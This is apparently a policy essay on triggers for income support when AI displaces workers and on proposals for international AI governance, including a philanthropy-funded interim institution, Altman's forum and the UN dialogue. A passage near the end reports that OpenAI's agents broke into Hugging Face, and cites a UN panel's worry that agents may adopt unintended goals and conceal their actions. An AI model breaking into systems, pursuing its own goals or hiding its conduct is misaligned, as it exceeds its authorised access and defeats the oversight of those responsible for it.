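The economist Claudia Sahm designed her rule in 2019 to start automatic payments early in a recession. It is much faster than the others because it measures the change in unemployment rather than its level. But a trigger based on unemployment might miss the first effects of AI, because firms can stop hiring long before they lay anyone off, and people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Windfall Trust therefore thinks hiring and the share of people in the labour force may be better signals.

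In the 2026 data, unemployment was 4.3 per cent, well below the trigger levels set by Anthropic and the optional Extended Benefits test. But in Senate testimony, Palagashvili cited two studies that found signs of weaker hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI. Neither found a broad rise in unemployment among exposed workers. A trigger based on young people's hiring might therefore have started support even though national unemployment was too low to do so.

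The benefit would also have to help the workers whose difficulties the signal measures. Longer unemployment insurance does nothing for a graduate who has never had a job, because people need a work history to claim it. Anthropic's monthly payments would cover new entrants who cannot find work, but only once national unemployment reached about 10 per cent. Starting those payments when entry-level hiring fell would make more sense.

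Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a national unemployment insurance system with extra help when layoffs rise sharply. New benefit claims are the obvious measure of layoffs because the government publishes them every week. However, Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims did not rise with unemployment in 2026, which researchers partly blame on differences between states' rules. If the extra help depended on a state's own claims, the state could make that help less likely to start by making benefits harder to claim.

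National figures can also hide severe local job losses. Chinese competition eliminated perhaps two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, according to Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*. That is fewer than 170,000 a year, or about 0.1 per cent of the workforce, too few to set off a national trigger. Regional triggers like Canada's would work better for factory towns, but they might not help if AI displaced accountants a few at a time in every city.

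### False alarms

A sensitive trigger will sometimes give a false alarm. The Sahm rule signaled a recession in the summer of 2024, but none followed. Unemployment had risen partly because immigrants and others were joining the workforce.

The cost of a false alarm depends on which payment it triggers. If it gave 500,000 unemployed people another 13 weeks of benefits at $480 a week, the government would spend about $3.1 billion, all of it on people without work. A single payment of $1,000 to every adult would cost more than $260 billion and go mostly to people who had kept their jobs. An early, sensitive trigger is therefore reasonable for unemployment insurance, while universal payments need a stricter trigger or a second signal that confirms the first.

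### AI or an ordinary recession?

Some schemes would pay only people displaced by AI. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give them longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. It also proposes a small universal payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector, that could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy. The combination handles uncertainty about the future well, but the insurance would still require someone to decide whether AI had caused a particular layoff.

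Employers can't be relied on to report whether automation caused a layoff. In March 2025, New York State added a checkbox to its mass-layoff notice form for employers to indicate whether automation was a cause. No employer ticked it in the first months. If ticking it gave employees better benefits at no cost to the employer, many employers probably would.

Recessions make it harder to tell whether automation caused a layoff. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. A firm might know that software could do a job but keep the employee until sales fell. The recession and the software would then both have caused the layoff, and even a careful investigator could not attribute it to just one of them.

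The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance instead, so that it is ready for any shock. That seems right for the first months after a layoff, when people need income whatever the cause. The cause matters more later, because someone whose occupation has disappeared may need a new one, while someone laid off in a downturn can often return to similar work. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner favour a limited, modernised form of TAA alongside other policies that would be useful in several futures. Officials would find it easier to decide whether an occupation was shrinking than to establish why each worker had lost a job.

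### Old computers and later legislatures

Even if a trigger starts a payment on time, people may still have to wait for the money. States could prepare by replacing their computer systems, testing them with a simulated surge in claims and collecting bank details before anyone needs to claim. These changes would be useful even if AI displaced very few workers, but they would not alter who is eligible. Casselman (2026), in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*, reports labour experts' warning that the benefits system would probably not cover many of the workers most at risk.

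A later Congress can also change the scheme. In 1981, to save money, Congress abolished the national trigger for Extended Benefits and raised the threshold for states. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of the following year. Congress let TAA's authorisation expire in July 2022, so the Department of Labor stopped approving new groups of workers. States can weaken a scheme too. In 2021, about half of them ended some or all of the federal pandemic benefits before they were due to expire.

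Expiry dates are more dangerous to automatic support than to an experimental safety rule. If the support law were permanent, opponents would have to win a vote to end it. Having workers contribute might protect it further, because people who have paid for a benefit tend to regard it as theirs. This helps explain why Social Security has lasted since 1935. Money already in workers' personal accounts would be even harder to take back, but the accounts would hold little for many years. Legislators may also prefer emergency cheques to an automatic formula, because voters tend to reward relief more than preparation.

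## A temporary international institution paid for by philanthropy

A government can support its workers without asking other countries, but can do little alone about a dangerous AI model trained abroad. International rules would help, though governments usually take years to negotiate them. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, propose that foundations pay for a temporary body in the meantime. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper.

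David Evan Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, is a senior fellow at the think tank and used to work on responsible AI at Meta. Anamitra Deb runs the responsible technology programme at Omidyar Network, which gives away money Pierre Omidyar made from eBay. Deb is therefore arguing that organisations like his employer should have a larger role in governing AI. Neither would obviously profit from the plan, but both may judge philanthropy's record more kindly than an outsider would.

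### Help with drafting laws

The institution's first job would be to help any legislature or regulator working on AI rules. Harris and Deb report that even California's legislators lack people with the right mix of technical and legal skills. If a small country wanted to require labels on AI-generated images, for example, the institution could send a lawyer to draft the clause and an engineer to explain which labels survive editing. It would also encourage countries to choose compatible rules, so that a company could not escape them by moving.

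The staff would prepare some rules before any government asked for them. They might design a worldwide system for registering and licensing AI models and test it with volunteers. The first country to make licensing compulsory could then use a system that already worked.

The institution would also bring together the organisations that write AI standards, such as an Adobe-led coalition on labelling AI content and the Chinese authorities working on the same problem. It would coordinate research on public problems such as climate change, and offer free courses. Much of this resembles Marchant and Wallach's coordinating committee, but the institution would have full-time staff who could draft laws as well as identify gaps in them.

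### The budget and the handover

Harris and Deb want one or more donors to give "tens of millions of dollars" for the first three years. The money would pay for 50 to 60 experts working in one place and for their travel and meetings. A gift of $50 million would come to about $300,000 a year for each expert. That is enough to hire good lawyers and policy specialists, but AI companies pay experienced engineers much more.

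This budget clearly would not cover one item on the list, a global version of the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that gives academics access to computing power. A US government task force estimated in 2023 that the American scheme alone would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Harris and Deb would reduce the cost by requiring AI companies to reserve some capacity for researchers, but a private institution could not impose that requirement.

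They say philanthropists could easily afford the institution. But by their own rough count, American private foundations gave about $100 million to AI governance and policy between 2018 and 2023, so $50 million would be half that six-year total. The claim looks more reasonable now, since donors have recently pledged more than $50 million to METR alone.

The institution would have no member states. It could therefore open quickly, without approval from any parliament, but governments would have no vote on its work. The plan does not specify who would appoint the director or decide which country's request to handle first.

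After three years, or sooner if possible, the donors would hand the institution and its assets to the United Nations, if the UN's leaders agreed. To prepare, the staff would follow UN working practices and record what succeeded and failed, so they could recommend a design for the permanent body. The plan has no procedure for closing the institution if the UN refuses it.

Two years later, the institution does not appear to have opened. UN officials had told Harris and Deb that a small team would grow into a full AI office by the end of 2025. The UN opened an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025, which may have made a private substitute seem less necessary.

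### How the Red Cross gained its authority

In February 1863, five citizens of Geneva formed a committee to help wounded soldiers. One of them, the businessman Henry Dunant, had seen thousands of men left without care after the battle of Solferino. The committee had no official authority, but it persuaded more than a dozen European governments to send delegates to a conference that October. The Swiss government then invited states to a formal conference, where twelve of them signed the first Geneva Convention in August 1864.

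The founders had a treaty within 18 months. This 1864 convention protected the wounded and those who treated them, but it did not mention the committee, which gained a firm right to visit prisoners of war only under the Geneva Conventions of 1949. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union had not joined the earlier convention on prisoners, and the committee could do almost nothing for the Soviet prisoners in German camps, more than three million of whom died.

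The International Committee of the Red Cross is still a private association under Swiss law, though governments now provide most of its money. Its history suggests that private founders can speed up a treaty. Its founders also needed a government to call the formal conference, so the AI institution should probably find a sponsoring state before it opens.

The Geneva committee had an easier subject, however. Each army wanted its own wounded to receive care from the enemy, and neither side gave up much of an advantage by agreeing to provide the same care. A country that leads in AI might lose some of its lead under a strict safety rule.

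Harris and Deb use a different precedent. In 1997, while the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in UN dues, the media owner Ted Turner promised the UN $1 billion and created the United Nations Foundation to pass on the money. The UN set up its own fund, with an advisory board under the Deputy Secretary-General, to control how it spent the gift. This is a good model for the handover but a poor one for the first three years, because the UN already had its authority from states when Turner gave it money.

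Turner's United Nations Foundation already does a little of what the interim institution would do. In February 2026 it brought ambassadors, UN officials and companies together at its New York office to discuss how to make the UN's new AI bodies effective, according to its *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

### An agency that starts with willing countries

In July 2026, Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, called for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both had been involved in the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, which philanthropists helped to fund. The agency would collect evidence, train regulators, and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also give governments a trusted place to share information about dangerous models, but it would not license every model.

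Chesterman and Hall would begin with a coalition of committed states, scientists, campaign groups and responsible companies, without insisting on a treaty first, because waiting for every country to agree "would mean paralysis". Countries such as Britain, India, Japan and Singapore could lead, so that neither the United States nor China could block the agency. The agency could also build on an existing network of government AI institutes, which includes the UK's.

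This would give the agency more legitimacy than a body created by foundations alone. But most of the frontier developers are American, and most of the others are Chinese. Without those two governments, the agency could improve testing methods but might have no models to test before their release.

The think tank that published the interim proposal has also published a plan for a treaty, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024). It suggests a short framework agreement on aims, followed by protocols with specific duties. The first protocol would sort AI by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, while riskier ones would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop extreme-risk systems until adequate safety measures existed.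 An agency would monitor compliance, and a separate body would settle disputes.

Governments protected the ozone layer with a similar pair of agreements. They signed the framework in March 1985, and the Montreal Protocol, which limited the harmful chemicals, took effect in January 1989. The process took almost four years, even though the chemicals had few producers and good substitutes were expected.

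### Altman's forum and access to American models

Sam Altman made a rival proposal in the Financial Times at the start of July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for an American-led forum of governments, independent experts and others. The forum would set standards, analyse the abilities and risks of AI models, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Altman hoped it could also limit the commercial pressure on companies to release models too early.

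The offer of access gives countries a reason to join. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), similarly offered help with civilian nuclear power, with safeguards against military use. Earlier in 2026, Altman had said the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, and that such a body would have to respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

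But Altman runs a company that would gain customers from such a forum, and the United States has been an unreliable supplier. Weeks before his article, a Commerce Department order on foreign access had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In September, the White House interrupted the British institute's access to new models. A country that accepted the forum's rules in return for American models could lose the models if Washington changed its policy. It would also be hard to tell whether developers were obeying the rules. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine a nuclear enrichment plant, while outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre.

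Chesterman and Hall objected that Altman's article did not mention the UN, whose first dialogue on AI governance was days away. They think companies should have a voice in international rules but not set the terms.

### A convention that waits for a trigger

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, would hold most of the negotiations much later. In *Idea*, a February post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill (2026) plans for an "intelligence explosion", in which advanced AI makes technology, including AI itself, develop far faster.

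The United States would first help define a threshold for the start of this period. Its technical benchmarks could include AI test results, investment and economic data, but a panel of leading experts would decide whether the world had crossed it. The US would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once it had. During that month it would hold a convention, and other countries could send delegates if they had verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, incomes for people whose work had lost its value, and the rights of any conscious AI systems.

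A declared starting point could make politicians pay attention. Delegates would know more about the technology than they would today, and could use better AI tools to analyse their options. MacAskill accepts that the plan works best if the explosion lasts months or a few years. The convention might begin too late if the explosion is faster, and ordinary diplomacy might be enough if it is slower.

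The panel could have trouble deciding when to act. Even with unusually good access to Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how much faster the company was improving its models. One month is also very short for writing treaties. The Bretton Woods conference lasted about three weeks, but its delegates started from existing drafts. An interim institution could write such drafts, so the two proposals would work better together.

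| Proposal | Who would start it | Who could take part | What would make others comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim institution | Foundations | 50 to 60 expert staff, with no member states | Nothing, until a government adopted its rules |
| International AI agency | A coalition of willing states and others | More countries over time | Agreement among its members |
| Framework convention and protocols | Governments, perhaps a core group | Eventually every country | Treaty obligations |
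| US-led forum | The United States | Countries and companies that follow the rules | Access to AI models |
| Intelligence explosion convention | The United States, after a trigger | Countries that pause AI development | The treaties it produced |

### The UN panel and dialogue by late 2026

UN members agreed to create a dialogue on AI governance in September 2024, the same month the interim proposal came out. They settled its terms in August 2025 and launched it the next month, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025). It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, 22 months after the agreement. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 people took part and 163 countries sent delegations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars,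 gives higher figures of more than 4,200 people and nearly 170 states.

The meeting produced no rules. In September, its two chairs published an 18-page summary that named four areas of emerging agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI's promise for development, the need to narrow gaps in computing power and skills, respect for human rights and especially the protection of children, and the need for countries to cooperate. Few governments would object to any of these when stated this generally.

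Countries disagreed more in their own statements. EJIL: Talk! found that the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules based on them. The scholars thought wider access to AI was the subject most likely to produce commitments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement harder. The next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

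The UN's scientific panel has been more productive. Its 40 experts serve for three years, independently of governments and companies. They published a preliminary report just before the Geneva meeting, and a fuller one is due in 2027. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, they found that most countries, including rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable new models. This finding supports the case for an institution that helps legislators.

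On 21 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its finding that the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that let them do so. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods could lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they did.

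Ten weeks is fast for the UN, though METR had published its own investigation almost four weeks earlier. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes that the panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory. The panel therefore cannot order OpenAI to change anything.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wanted the framework in place by next year, with credible independent oversight. But Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* says the summit did not aim to adopt a treaty or binding rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so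 his successor will have to pursue the framework.

The UN has also been building capacity in individual countries. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that its capacity-building network has 27 centres in five regions and that Guterres has proposed a fund for it. A UN official quoted by Mediafax said rich countries had about 500 incident-response teams, while low-income countries had six. Foundations could probably help sooner by paying for experts at these centres than by opening a new headquarters, although the centres would not draft a global licensing system.

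### Mandate, donors and delay

The most basic objection to the interim institution is that no state would have authorised it. Harris and Deb agree that such a body needs a democratic mandate in the long run, and chose the word "interim" partly for that reason. This answers the objection fairly well when the institution is giving advice, because a parliament that asks for help with a bill can reject the draft, and its own vote gives the law its authority.

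The answer is weaker for the other tasks. The proposal includes help with "legislative strategy", which in many countries would look like foreign lobbying. American tax law also penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying, though it makes an exception for technical advice that a legislative body has requested in writing. The institution would be easier to defend if it worked only in response to written requests and published every draft.

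The second objection is that a few donors from rich countries would shape rules for everyone. Two of the best-known funders of AI safety work, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Harris and Deb accept that philanthropic money is always political. They want checks on the donors, with advice from civil society, but do not specify the checks. They cite the Gates Foundation's support for the World Health Organization (WHO) as a success. In 2018 and 2019, the foundation gave the WHO $531 million, more than any government except the United States. But member states still governed the WHO, while the interim institution would have nobody to balance its donors.

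Donors would have less influence if their gifts were irrevocable and a board with members from several regions decided how to spend the money. Limiting each donor's share would also help, although raising money from many foundations would take longer than accepting one large gift.

Critics could also argue that a stopgap would let governments postpone a treaty. In 1947, for example, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as a provisional arrangement until they could create an International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved that organization, and the provisional agreement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But the agreement cut tariffs greatly during those 47 years, so a long-lived stopgap can still be better than nothing.

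The institution could not have reduced pressure for an AI treaty by much in 2026, because there was little to begin with. Even the Barbados summit did not seek one. Tested drafts might make a treaty more likely by giving negotiators a starting point, as the Geneva committee did. The greater danger is that the institution's staff and donors would want it to continue after it had stopped being useful. The founders could prevent this by setting a date for it to close unless the UN or a minimum number of governments agrees to take it over.
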